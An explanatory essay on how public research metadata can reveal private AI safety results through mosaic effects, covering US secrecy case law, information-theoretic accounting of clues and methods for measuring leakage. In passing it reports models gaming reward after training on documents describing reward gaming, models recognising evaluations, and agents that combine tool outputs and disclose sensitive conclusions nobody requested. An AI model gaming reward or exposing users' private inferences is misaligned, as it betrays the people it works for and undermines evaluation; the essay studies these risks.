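# Mosaic effects and metadata leakage in sensitive AI safety research

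## Research metadata and what it can reveal

Research metadata is information about a piece of research other than its full text, including its title, abstract, authors, references, dates, funding and registry entries. Libraries and search engines rely on it, and most of it is open to anyone, even when the research itself is not. This matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, because some of its researchers keep a paper private when it describes a dangerous capability or an unfixed weakness. Their funder may still list the grant, and their later papers may cite the work.

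The *Barcelona Declaration on Open Research Information*, from research organisations that want such records to be free for everyone, lists what the records include. Besides the items above, it covers authors' affiliations, publication venues, and descriptions of software, data, samples and instruments. It exempts information that would be unethical to share. For the rest, it favours standard formats and persistent identifiers, such as a permanent number for each author or paper. These help librarians, and anyone else, follow one researcher through a dozen databases.

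Records that reveal little separately may reveal something sensitive when a reader combines them. This is the mosaic effect. The US government's current definition comes from its budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, in OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), a memorandum on open data that remains in effect according to the Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*. There the mosaic effect is the risk that a data set will compromise a protected interest, such as privacy or national security, once someone puts it together with other available information. Before releasing anything potentially sensitive, agencies must consider other public data "in any medium and from any source". That is a demanding standard, since no agency knows everything that is already public. (Secrecy law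 has its own, older version of the idea.)

In an invented example, four researchers test whether the safeguards that make a company's AI model refuse dangerous biology questions still work after the company updates the model. They find a situation in which the safeguards fail, and they keep the paper private because the company has no fix yet. But the paper's title, "Durability of Refusals in Biology Assistants", is public. So is the author list, which has two machine-learning researchers, a virologist and an engineer employed by the company. The funder's website shows an eighteen-month grant for work on "safeguard persistence after model updates", with a start date. The repository that holds the paper has also sent its forty references to a public citation index, and nine of them concern a single narrow technique.

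Each of these records is unremarkable alone, but someone who reads all of them can guess whose model the group tested, what sort of event precedes the failure, which technique is related to it, and whom to ask. The guess may be wrong. For example, the group may have included the nine references because it tried the technique and ruled it out. But the reader still has only a short list of possibilities to check, rather than a whole field.

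### What makes the research sensitive

Most AI safety research is not sensitive. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that research on managing AI's risks is often in the mutual interest of competing companies and countries, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Sensitive research falls mainly into three areas.

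Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone, say, make a chemical or biological weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue for publishing the results because governments and outside experts need the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. They also accept that some details could help a malicious user, and recommend that developers leave those out, show them to an independent body, and print that body's statement in the public report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper on outside testing, raises the same concern about detailed test transcripts and suggests redacting them.

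Another area is unfixed weaknesses in safeguards, as in the invented project. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends sharing a specific vulnerability only with those who need it for a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency, until someone has patched it or a set time has passed, for example twelve months.

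The hardest cases to recognise are methods that make a model both safer and more capable. The earlier edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing a system for dangerous capabilities from drawing more of them out, and states that methods for the latter "could be sensitive to share". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND on how AI companies might protect their technical know-how, gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as a historical example. In this standard alignment technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. An outsider who had obtained the technique before publication would not have gained a finished model, but could have used it to make all their later language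 models more usable.

### Four things that can leak

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gave this subject much of its vocabulary. It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, and distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility, even one already in print. The typology is useful here for classifying leaks, but Bostrom expressly declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are.

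Research metadata can reveal that a result exists, where to look for it, how it works, or who knows it. It may reveal one of these without the others, and how useful each is depends on the reader.

Disclosure of existence means revealing that a capability, weakness or result exists without saying how it works. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can make it more likely that someone else will try to repeat it and succeed. This helps most when a reader has the skill to work out the rest but doubts whether to try. A rival laboratory fits that description well, because it has the staff and computers but must choose among projects that may come to nothing. In Bostrom's terms, the rival poses a competitiveness hazard, since it can harm the first laboratory's position without malice.

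The invented paper's title, "Durability of Refusals", does not disclose that a weakness exists, because it would also suit a paper that found the refusals perfectly durable. "Failure of Refusals after Model Updates" would have disclosed one. Even then, readers might learn little if they already expected weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are distributing models with biological and chemical misuse capabilities behind safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. Readers would learn a good deal more from a title reporting the failure of a safeguard thought to be sound.

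Bostrom's attention hazard applies most directly to information about where to look. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless ways of doing it, and a discussion that focuses on the most potent few shortens the search. This can help a criminal who would never have thought of the idea. Nonlinear, an incubator for new organisations, makes this point in a digest of writing on information hazards: a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind, and may miss an insight that experts find straightforward yet pick it up from elsewhere. The digest gives the example of poisoning Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but which others began to do once it had been in the news. This single anecdote concerns a crime that needs almost no skill. A pointer to a difficult technique is of very little use to a criminal who lacks the means to follow it up.

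A private paper is meant to protect the details of how a method works, and metadata seldom contains them. The exception is an idea small enough to fit in a title or an abstract. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some valuable methods can be stated in a few sentences, and that an insight's strategic value does not seem to correlate with how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which could have leaked through one overheard phone call. The paper that introduced the transformer is titled "Attention Is All You Need", which comes close to giving the idea away. Such methods can also be useful to people with few resources, because techniques applied to a finished model are relatively cheap. A small team or even one person might use them on a model that anyone can download.

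If an AI system is trained on the public web, the information that would matter most is how a test works. Bengio and colleagues count evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested, among the growing obstacles to testing. If descriptions of a test enter the training data, a later model may recognise the test or have already seen the answers. There is also some evidence that descriptions of bad behaviour can encourage it. In a 2025 research note, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents asserting that the company's model, Claude, often games its reward signal. The models then gamed their own reward signals more often, although the documents contained no instructions. But ordinary safety training afterwards removed the effect, and the larger data set ran to 150 million tokens, or roughly 112 million words, whereas a title and abstract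 come to perhaps two hundred words. It is much more plausible that a person would use an AI system to collect and compare scattered records than that the records would change the system's behaviour.

An author list reveals who knows a secret. People overlook this leak most easily because crediting authors seems harmless. Bostrom calls the danger to those named a knowing-too-much hazard, meaning that possessing some information makes a person a target. The list may be the most useful record of all to a state intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts on how outsiders might acquire AI companies' methods, and the workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence first, which means approaching people through bribery, extortion, seduction or an apparently innocent conversation at a conference. Their report's second-highest class of attacker, which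 includes many foreign intelligence agencies, can put the equivalent of a hundred experienced people and ten million dollars into a year-long operation. Such an attacker doesn't need the paper if the author list leads it to the virologist who did the work.

Less capable readers can use authors' names too. The same experts judged social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) to be feasible even for an amateur with a thousand dollars and a few days. A rival laboratory can offer one of the authors a job. But the experts were assessing the theft of valuable methods from companies, and their judgements do not measure how often a published author list has led anyone to a private safety result.

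### When a leak saves work

This section examines what a reader can infer about a private piece of AI safety research from its public metadata, using single records or several combined. An inference matters only to the extent that it saves the reader work. A true inference may be useless because the reader already knew it, could have found it as quickly another way, or can do nothing with it.

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, written in the McCarthy years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that information adds to what a community knows only if it differs substantially from what the community already had. He also argued that information loses value as everyone else's knowledge advances, so labeling a library of research secret doesn't protect it for long. Nonlinear's digest calls the same consideration "counterfactual rarity", meaning how many others already know something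 or will soon find it regardless.

As a rough illustration using the invented project, suppose a rival group wants to find the weakness and has ten techniques to examine, one of which is right. Each takes a month to examine, so working through them in random order would take five and a half months on average. If the reference list points the group to the right technique, it needs only one month, and the leak saves an average of four and a half. The list saves no time if a public blog post has already named the technique, and it helps little if the company repairs the safeguard in the third week. It also saves no time for someone who cannot carry out the technique, unless they can pass the tip to someone who can.

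Withholding these records also has a downside, because they save honest researchers work. Wiener described an equation that came up in three wartime projects at three levels of secrecy. None of the three teams could learn of the others, so each had to work out the method independently, losing six months to a year and probably more. A line in a shared index might have prevented this duplication.

Proposals for handling sensitive AI research differ over how much a record alone reveals. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants a public log of every decision to withhold material. Each entry would give the level of restriction, the date for reconsidering it, the categories of material withheld, and the names of the committee members who signed. Navaie holds that publishing the existence of a restriction and its basic rationale lets others audit the decision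 without defeating the restriction. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, at least about biology. Its guidance makes the research question and scientific field public by default, but lets evaluators withhold the specific sub-field and any part of the question that would expose a hazardous threat model. It reserves for trusted networks even the information that a model can be exploited, when neither the model nor the method is named.

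For the invented project, a log entry under Navaie's plan might record that the authors have withheld details of a safeguard failure, that the committee will review the decision in twelve months, and that three named people have signed. An outsider would learn that the weakness exists, roughly how long it may stay open, and who has seen it. Whether that defeats the restriction depends on the outsider, and neither proposal is based on a trial with one. The Forum based its tiers on discussions among experts. Navaie's audit of eight alignment papers measured how consistently raters applied a scoring scheme and did not test what a hostile reader could do with the log.

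## The mosaic theory in secrecy law

American courts were ruling on the mosaic effect decades before the budget office included it in guidance on open data. Lawyers call it the mosaic theory. The government uses it to justify withholding a record that looks harmless, arguing that an adversary who has other pieces might use the record to complete a picture. The argument comes up mainly in two settings. When someone suing the government demands evidence, officials may invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if it would endanger national security. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but officials may withhold them under one of the law's nine exemptions.

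### What the courts accepted

The theory's best-known wording comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the suits against government agencies. Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. To continue their suit, they needed the NSA to admit or deny the interception. The Secretary of Defense replied that either answer would expose what the agency could collect.

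Even a bare yes or no might reveal which communications the NSA can intercept. Suppose one plaintiff had sent telegrams to officials in Hanoi and another had telephoned them. If the NSA admitted intercepting the first plaintiff's messages and denied intercepting the second's calls, Hanoi would have good reason to stop using telegrams. The court reasoned similarly and described modern intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger operations.

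The government had to show only a "reasonable danger" that the answer would reveal military secrets, not prove that anyone would draw the inference, and the court owed its judgement "utmost deference". Officials filed a public affidavit and several secret ones, and the NSA's deputy director testified to the trial judge in private, with the plaintiffs' lawyers excluded. The appeals judges read the secret material and upheld the claim in full, even for a telegram-collection programme that Congress had already exposed in public hearings. The trial judge had thought so much was known about this programme that an answer would do no further harm.

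Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, had also read the secret affidavits. He thought his colleagues had taken them at face value and had not weighed them against what was already public. A mosaic claim depends on this comparison, because one more piece matters only if it adds to what the adversary has.

The mosaic argument reached the Supreme Court in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a dispute over research metadata. The case concerned MKULTRA, a programme of research on controlling human behaviour that the CIA funded between 1953 and 1966. The programme had 149 subprojects and involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. Two requesters asked for the grant proposals, the contracts and the names of the institutions and individuals that had done the work. The CIA released the proposals and contracts, but withheld the names of all the researchers and of 21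 institutions that had not agreed to disclosure. The reverse happens when an AI safety paper is kept private but its authors are publicly known.

A statute made the CIA's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources". The agency could withhold the researchers' names by showing only that they had provided information related to its intelligence work, but it needed the mosaic theory to withhold the names of their institutions. The director had concluded that an observer who knew about the project could often identify the researcher from the institution, and the Court found this reasonable. It also held that the director deserved great deference because he, unlike judges, knew "the whole picture".

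The inference is plausible, because there were on average just over two researchers per institution and the released proposals described the work. Someone who knew the university might have had only one department to search. But the Court cited no attempt to identify a researcher this way. The one affidavit it quoted in support concerned damage to the CIA's relations with the institutions and did not address how a reader would get from an institution to a name.

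The Court also thought that if foreign governments had learned which public journals and open research projects the CIA was using for MKULTRA, they might have inferred the project's general nature and scope. A reference list could support the same kind of inference.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but called the class of records that the CIA could now withhold "boundless". Under FOIA's first exemption, which covers classified material, the agency would have had to show that it had properly classified the names and that releasing them could damage national security. The majority's reading of the statute let it withhold the names without showing either. The agency had once classified the lists, but it then declassified them and declined to reverse this even when the trial judge urged it to.

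David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, traced the theory's later growth in a 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal. The doctrine had hardly changed for years, but agencies began to assert it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen named *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002) as perhaps the worst example. The government had closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the press and public, without having to justify closing any particular one, on the theory that scattered facts from them might help terrorists. The appeals court accepted the closure, while remarking that it could not see the mosaic. Another appeals court had rejected the same reasoning a few weeks earlier, in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, partly because it saw no limit to the argument. *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*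 (2012) describes how the government also used the theory to defeat detainees' petitions challenging their detention.

### Classification by compilation

The rules on classified information contain a narrower version of the idea. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, allows classification by compilation, in which officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e), the compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not reveal and that meets the order's standards for classification.

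*Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020), a study of how courts review secrecy claims, sets out the usual standards. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include system vulnerabilities and scientific matters relating to national security. An authorised official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

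As an example, suppose a defence agency funds the invented project on refusals and four others. Each university puts its own title on its website without naming the agency:

- Durability of Refusals in Biology Assistants
- Rare Outputs under Repeated Sampling
- Regression Tests for Safety Filters
- Behaviour Drift in Retrained Models
- Scheduling Updates to Deployed Systems

An official then puts all five in one list, headed "Safeguards Programme". The list shows that these projects serve a single programme and that most of them concern what happens when a developer changes a model. None of the titles reveals this association on its own. A reader could infer from it that the agency expects safeguards to fail at that point.

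To classify the list, an official must also be able to describe how the inference would damage national security. This might be possible if the programme concerns a model the armed forces use and the weakness has not been fixed. It would be much harder if researchers had been discussing such failures at conferences for years.

Other lists would fail sooner. An alphabetical list of all the AI grants the agency made in a year might have four hundred titles and reveal only that the agency funds AI research. If one of the five titles had been "Refusals Fail after Model Updates", that title alone would have disclosed the finding. The list would have added nothing to it, and the agency would have had to consider whether to classify the title itself.

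The compilation rule is therefore more limited than the mosaic theory. It depends on what a particular set of items reveals, which anyone with access to the set can check, while the mosaic theory depends on what an unknown reader might learn by combining an item with other information they may or may not have. Perlin notes that an earlier executive order expressly covered damage that information might cause "in the context of other information". The 2009 order dropped those words, but courts continued to accept mosaic arguments under it.

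A real dispute over something close to a list of project titles concerns USAspending.gov, the public register of federal spending. According to Unredacted's *Oversight Needed to Address Underreporting and Inconsistencies on Federal Award Website* (2014), government auditors found that the CIA and three other agencies were not reporting contracts for their unclassified programmes, although no guidance clearly exempted them. The CIA said that its unclassified programmes support its classified ones, so reporting on the former "inexorably leads to insights about the latter". This may well be true of some contracts, but the CIA's explanation covers every unclassified contract it has, whereas the compilation rule would require an official to identify the association that the entries reveal.

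A private laboratory cannot classify anything, and the order does not govern its publication list. The laboratory can still usefully ask the rule's two questions before putting the list online.

### *United States v. Progressive*

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the first case discussed so far in which someone had actually assembled a mosaic. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, had commissioned an article on nuclear secrecy from Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot. Morland had an economics degree, had taken a few undergraduate science courses, and had no access to classified documents. He set out to discover the basic design of the hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic explosion sets off a much larger one.

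He read books, government publications and encyclopedia articles, including one by the physicist Edward Teller. He toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewed scientists and officials who knew he was a journalist. Over several months he combined what he had learned into a single account with diagrams.

In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing the article. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons regardless of who produces the data. An executive order on classification reaches only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government argued that the article contained important concepts that nobody had published. It also argued that it could suppress even an article compiled entirely from public facts if the author's synthesis of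 them would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent person could have found the same material.

Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes resources that few countries have. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster by helping it avoid some dead ends. Because he also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, his ruling leaves open whether the compilation argument would have succeeded alone.

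By this time the government's own efforts at secrecy were confirming what Morland had written. The lawsuit showed readers that an amateur's guess, which they could not have checked themselves, was at least close. A government expert then stated in a public affidavit that the article went far beyond earlier publications in identifying the design that American weapons used. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's affidavits were giving information away, and officials classified their letter. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government revealed the report's importance by withdrawing it.

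In late August, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected public documents about nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to another senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter in mid-September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress a compilation of public facts.

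The case is good evidence that a persistent outsider can reconstruct much of a closely guarded design. It doesn't cleanly test what documents alone reveal, because Morland also had tours and interviews, and he soon had to correct part of his account. The case also shows how trying to suppress information can confirm it. If twenty people have posted guesses about the weakness in a company's AI model, and the company asks one of them to take the post down, it has probably told the other nineteen which guess to work on.

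### Whether anyone can test a mosaic claim

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) distinguishes two uses of the idea. It is uncontroversial as a description, since insignificant pieces of information can become significant in combination. It becomes controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting their data. Justifying any of these also requires knowing how likely the combination is, how much harm it would do and what would be lost through secrecy. For example, the records of the invented refusals project reveal more together than separately, but that doesn't settle whether the funder should take down its grant page.

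Pozen objects that courts have let agencies omit these further steps. In the abstract of his note, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he accepts that the theory is essentially valid but argues that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and prone to overbreadth.

Pozen explained both complaints in the interview with WNYC Studios. When an agency claims that some adversary might use a record in some unknown way, a requester can hardly rebut it. The requester doesn't know what else the adversary has, and no later event would show that the agency was wrong. The argument also has no natural stopping point, because almost any fact becomes more dangerous in the context of some other fact. Since people always interpret new information in light of what they already know, Pozen concluded that every secrecy case is essentially a mosaic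 case. He saw no reason for judges to treat a claim differently because the government uses the metaphor.

There is still a serious case for deferring to agencies. An agency knows about other secret programmes and what foreign intelligence services have looked for in the past, and a judge will see only a small part of this. The Supreme Court observed in *Sims* that merely explaining why information must stay secret could convey something valuable to a foreign intelligence service. A court can also correct a mistaken refusal by ordering the record's release later, but it can't undo a mistaken release.

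These considerations justify some deference, but they do not justify accepting a claim that contains no particulars. An agency sees more of the picture than a judge does, yet it too must guess what an adversary holds. It also bears much of the blame for a harmful release and little of the cost of needless secrecy, so it has reason to err towards withholding. Pozen's own position was that judges should defer to plausible arguments without giving up their power of review. An agency could describe the other pieces, the inference and the resulting harm, in private if necessary, and the judge could then ask whether the inference follows. (A mathematical test for combined clues, the subject of the next section, would make that question more exact.)

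Courts have occasionally done something like this. By Pozen's count in 2005, the government had lost only one FOIA case in which it invoked the theory, though he noted that it wins most national security cases anyway. In that case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could use the pattern to avoid such searches. The court did its own analysis, found the threat too weak to justify withholding the statistics, and ordered their release.

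A medical privacy case raised the same question. According to a Department of Justice summary, a 1982 ruling let the Navy withhold the total quantities of drugs it had supplied to the doctor's office that serves Congress. The list named no patients, but the trial court thought that a reader who knew what the drugs were for could learn intimate details of the patients' care. The appeals court disagreed the following year, holding that the mere possibility of linking a drug to a particular person was not enough to justify withholding the list.

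Perlin tried to measure how closely judges usually look at the government's secrecy claims. The study covers federal decisions on FOIA's exemption for classified material after the 2009 executive order, using every relevant decision Perlin found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. Perlin scored the government's written justifications from 0, for only boilerplate such as a statement that a record contained intelligence sources and methods, to 3, for describing a concrete harm and explaining how disclosure would cause it. Perlin assigned the scores without looking at the outcomes, and ten Yale students who scored a random subset gave the same scores on average.

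Courts upheld the government in 16 of the 21 decisions with the worst justifications (76.2 per cent) and in 35 of the 41 with the best (85.4 per cent). They ruled against the government in five of all 106 decisions. Neither the quality of the justification nor any other factor Perlin tested, such as the judges' party or whether they had read the records, had a statistically significant effect.

Perlin concludes that most courts rubber-stamp these claims. The first figure supports that criticism, because judges could have asked for a better explanation and usually did not. The lack of a significant effect is weaker evidence for it. With so few decisions, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the nine-point gap runs from 12 points in favour of the worst justifications to 30 points in favour of the best, so the quality of a justification may matter a good deal. The study also covers classified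 records in general and did not separate out mosaic claims. Perlin acknowledges that a secret may be real even when it is badly explained.

In 1982, FBI director William Webster published an article about "Operation Mosaic", an FBI test of how people might combine records released under FOIA with later releases or with their own knowledge. Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who has filed many requests with the FBI, asked for the files. The FBI had internally listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, but it then told him that it had destroyed some and that the rest were unrelated to his request. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained how it reached these conclusions, and sent the case back. The court did not rule on the mosaic theory, and its opinion does not report the test's results.

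The theory also came up in a separate case that Shapiro and other requesters brought over the FBI's records of its own searches. The bureau had refused to release any such records from the past 25 years if the original request concerned investigative files. It feared that a knowledgeable requester could use them to detect the rare occasions when it had lawfully concealed a file's existence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016). Judge Randolph Moss rejected the blanket policy. The following year, the FBI defended withholding particular search records, and he largely agreed. These records were "part of a complex mosaic" about continuing operations in one area of domestic terrorism, on which the FBI had received a very large number of requests, according to *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017), the Department of Justice's summary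 of that ruling. The judge could therefore see what other information a requester might have and why one more record might matter.

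## How separate clues add up

We can measure how much one more record adds by comparing the number of possibilities a reader has left before and after seeing it. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures the reduction in bits. A clue provides one bit if it halves a list of equally likely possibilities, two bits if it cuts the list to a quarter, and so on.

Suppose a private paper describes a weakness in a company's AI model, and a rival group can think of 4,096 weaknesses it might be, all equally likely. Halving 4,096 twelve times leaves one, so the rival needs twelve bits of information to identify the weakness. The paper's title fits only 1 in 16 of the candidates, which gives the rival four bits. The authors' earlier work fits 1 in 8 of those that remain (three bits), and an entry in a research registry fits 1 in 4 of the rest (two bits). The rival now has eight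 candidates and needs three more bits.

If the rival tests one candidate a day in random order, finding the right one among n candidates takes (n + 1)/2 days on average.

| Records the rival has read | Bits gained | Candidates left | Expected search (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,096 | 2,048.5 |
| Title | 4 | 256 | 128.5 |
| Title and authors' record | 7 | 32 | 16.5 |
| Title, authors' record and registry entry | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |

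The title accounts for most of the time saved because it comes first, when the search is longest. The registry entry saves only twelve days, but that could determine whether a rival finds the weakness before it is fixed. If the company will release a fix in eight days, a rival with 32 candidates has a one in four chance of finding the weakness in time, while a rival with eight candidates is certain to find it. With no records at all, the chance would be 1 in 512. The government's mosaic argument can therefore be right about a particular record, even a minor one.

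The general rule needs a little notation. Write S for the secret and X for a record. The mutual information I(S; X) is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces a reader's uncertainty about S, averaged over everything that X might have been. (Some titles give away more than others. In the example every possible title fits 1 in 16 of the candidates, so the average is also four bits.) For several records, the chain rule gives the total:

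I(S; X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ I(S; Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all n records. Each term is what a record adds for a reader who already has the ones before it. In the example the terms are 4, 3 and 2.

A reader learns the same total amount from a set of records in any order, but the amount each record adds can depend on the order. Any estimate of how many bits a registry entry leaks must therefore specify what the reader has already seen. Judge Bazelon made much the same complaint about *Halkin*.

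The example also assumes that the rival reads every clue correctly. Suppose instead that the rival's reading of the registry entry is wrong one time in five, perhaps because the entry describes an approach that the researchers later dropped. The rival tests the eight favoured candidates first and then, if they all fail, the other 24. The expected search is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × (8 + 12.5), or 7.7 days. The entry is now worth slightly less than one bit rather than two, but it still cuts the expected search by more than half, so an unreliable clue can be well worth following if it is quick to check.

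### Clues that repeat and clues that interlock

Suppose the registry entry gives only the project's field, biology, and the title already contains the word "Biology". If 1 in 4 of the 4,096 candidates concern biology, the entry provides two bits to someone who reads it first. It adds nothing after the title, because all 256 remaining candidates concern biology, so the last term in the chain rule is zero. The rival has then gained seven bits rather than nine and has 32 candidates left, which take 16.5 days to search on average.

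Such records are redundant, so adding up their separate values overstates the leak. In this case the total is two bits too high, which makes the number of remaining candidates look four times smaller than it is.

The opposite case is the strict form of the mosaic effect, in which two records reveal everything together but nothing separately. Suppose a group tests one model from each of two companies, Northgate and Southmoor, and one fails. The paper's abstract calls the models A and B and reports which one failed. Slides from another talk mention which company's model was A. Before seeing either record, a reader considers all four combinations of these two facts equally likely.

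| Abstract: which model failed | Slides: whose model was A | Secret: whose model failed |
|---|---|---|
| A (0) | Northgate (0) | Northgate (0) |
| A (0) | Southmoor (1) | Southmoor (1) |
| B (1) | Northgate (0) | Southmoor (1) |
| B (1) | Southmoor (1) | Northgate (0) |

The secret is the exclusive-or of the two records, so it is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Someone who has only the abstract learns that A failed, which leaves the first two rows of the table and even odds on each company. The slides alone also leave even odds. In the chain rule, whichever record the reader finds first contributes zero bits and the other contributes one. This is synergy, where records reveal more together than the sum of what they reveal separately.

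Synergy and redundancy call for different precautions. In a synergistic leak, the abstract and the slides reveal the sensitive information only when combined, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will approve both. Withholding either one prevents the leak. A redundant leak is much easier to notice because each record reveals the information on its own, but preventing it requires withholding all of them.

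Computer scientists met these problems in databases and distinguish inference from aggregation. In an inference attack, a user combines permitted answers to work out a forbidden one. If a payroll system gives out totals but not individual salaries, someone can ask for the total for a team of six, then for the total without the manager, and subtract to get the manager's salary. In aggregation, a collection may be more sensitive than any item in it, which is also the basis of the legal rule on compilations. Farkas and Jajodia surveyed the research on inference in 2002. A database's operator can log each user's questions and refuse one that would complete the set. Nobody keeps such a log for records scattered across a funder's website, a university's staff pages and a citation index.

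*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents put such pieces together. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a calendar or a search engine. In each of 1,000 invented cases, a user asks the agent for something harmless. The tools' outputs must also support a sensitive conclusion that the task does not require, but only when two or more of them are combined.

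In one study's example, an employee asks an assistant for a weekly expense report that will go to a manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch. The contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. The assistant writes in the report that the employee may be looking for another job. In the full test, six models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent.

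The conditions are looser than in the exclusive-or case. Qiao and colleagues say an output supports a conclusion only if it justifies high confidence, so a single output may shift the odds considerably and still count as insufficient. A search about non-compete agreements, for example, is already suggestive. Clues that simply add up can also meet the conditions. None of the three records in the 4,096 example would narrow the list to ten candidates by itself, but all three together do. The high rate of disclosure therefore doesn't show that true synergy is common. The cases were also synthetic, and the task required the agent to collect every piece, whereas an outsider has to find the pieces first. The test does show that current models readily combine the pieces once they have them, even when nobody asks for the conclusion.

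### Leakage, reading and guessing

In practice nobody has a list of 4,096 equally likely weaknesses. Researchers more often measure leakage by giving a reader, which may be a person or an AI model, the public record and a set of questions about the secret, and then counting the right answers. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, argues that this count mixes three different quantities:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

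The leakage rate is the share of questions whose answers are stated or implied in the public record. It depends only on the record. Reading accuracy is the share of those questions that a particular reader gets right. Lucky guesses are the reader's right answers to the remaining questions, measured as a share of all questions.

For example, suppose there are 100 questions about a private paper and the public record supports answers to 20 of them. A reader gets 15 of those right and correctly guesses 30 of the other 80. The leakage rate is 20 per cent and the reading accuracy is 75 per cent, but the reader's score is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.30, or 45 per cent. Treating that score as the leakage rate would overstate the leakage more than twofold. A careful reader that made no guesses would score 15 per cent on the same record.

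Guessing works well when some answers are much more common than others. If nine in ten private papers on safeguards report a failure, someone who always answers "yes" when asked whether a given paper reports one will be right 90 per cent of the time without opening any records. The records contribute no information to these answers, so an experimenter has to score such guesses separately to measure the leak.

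Al Ameen tested the idea on sixteen invented firms, each with a private history and a generated public record covering eighteen months. The test used 128 questions that an adversary might want answered, such as whether the firm was about to be acquired or how many months of cash it had left. Excluding cases with no usable answer left 1,842 combinations of firm and question to score. Two versions of Al Ameen's own program and four language models attempted the questions. The program applies rules and statistics to passages in the record and doesn't generate text, while the language models received each firm's entire record.

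No reader answered 56 of the 128 questions correctly for any firm, and none attempted 19 of those. Yet giving the most common answer to each question, without reading anything, was right in 479 of the 1,842 cases, or 26 per cent. When Al Ameen let the program fall back on such guesses, it got 512 right, 465 of them by guessing. Of these correct guesses, 359 were "no", for example when the question was whether an acquisition was pending. Firms do not announce that no acquisition is pending, so these answers counted as correct although nothing had leaked.

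An accurate quotation does not rule out a guess either. Al Ameen required the language models to support their answers with quotations from the record, then had judges who had not seen the answer key check whether the quoted text established the model's conclusion. Among correct answers with accurate quotations, the text established the conclusion in 35 of 54 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 3 of 98 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One answer cited a sentence about the previous year's accounts as evidence that no funding round was in preparation. Anyone who demonstrates a leak by having a model name the hidden weakness and quote a registry entry therefore still needs to check that the entry supports the answer.

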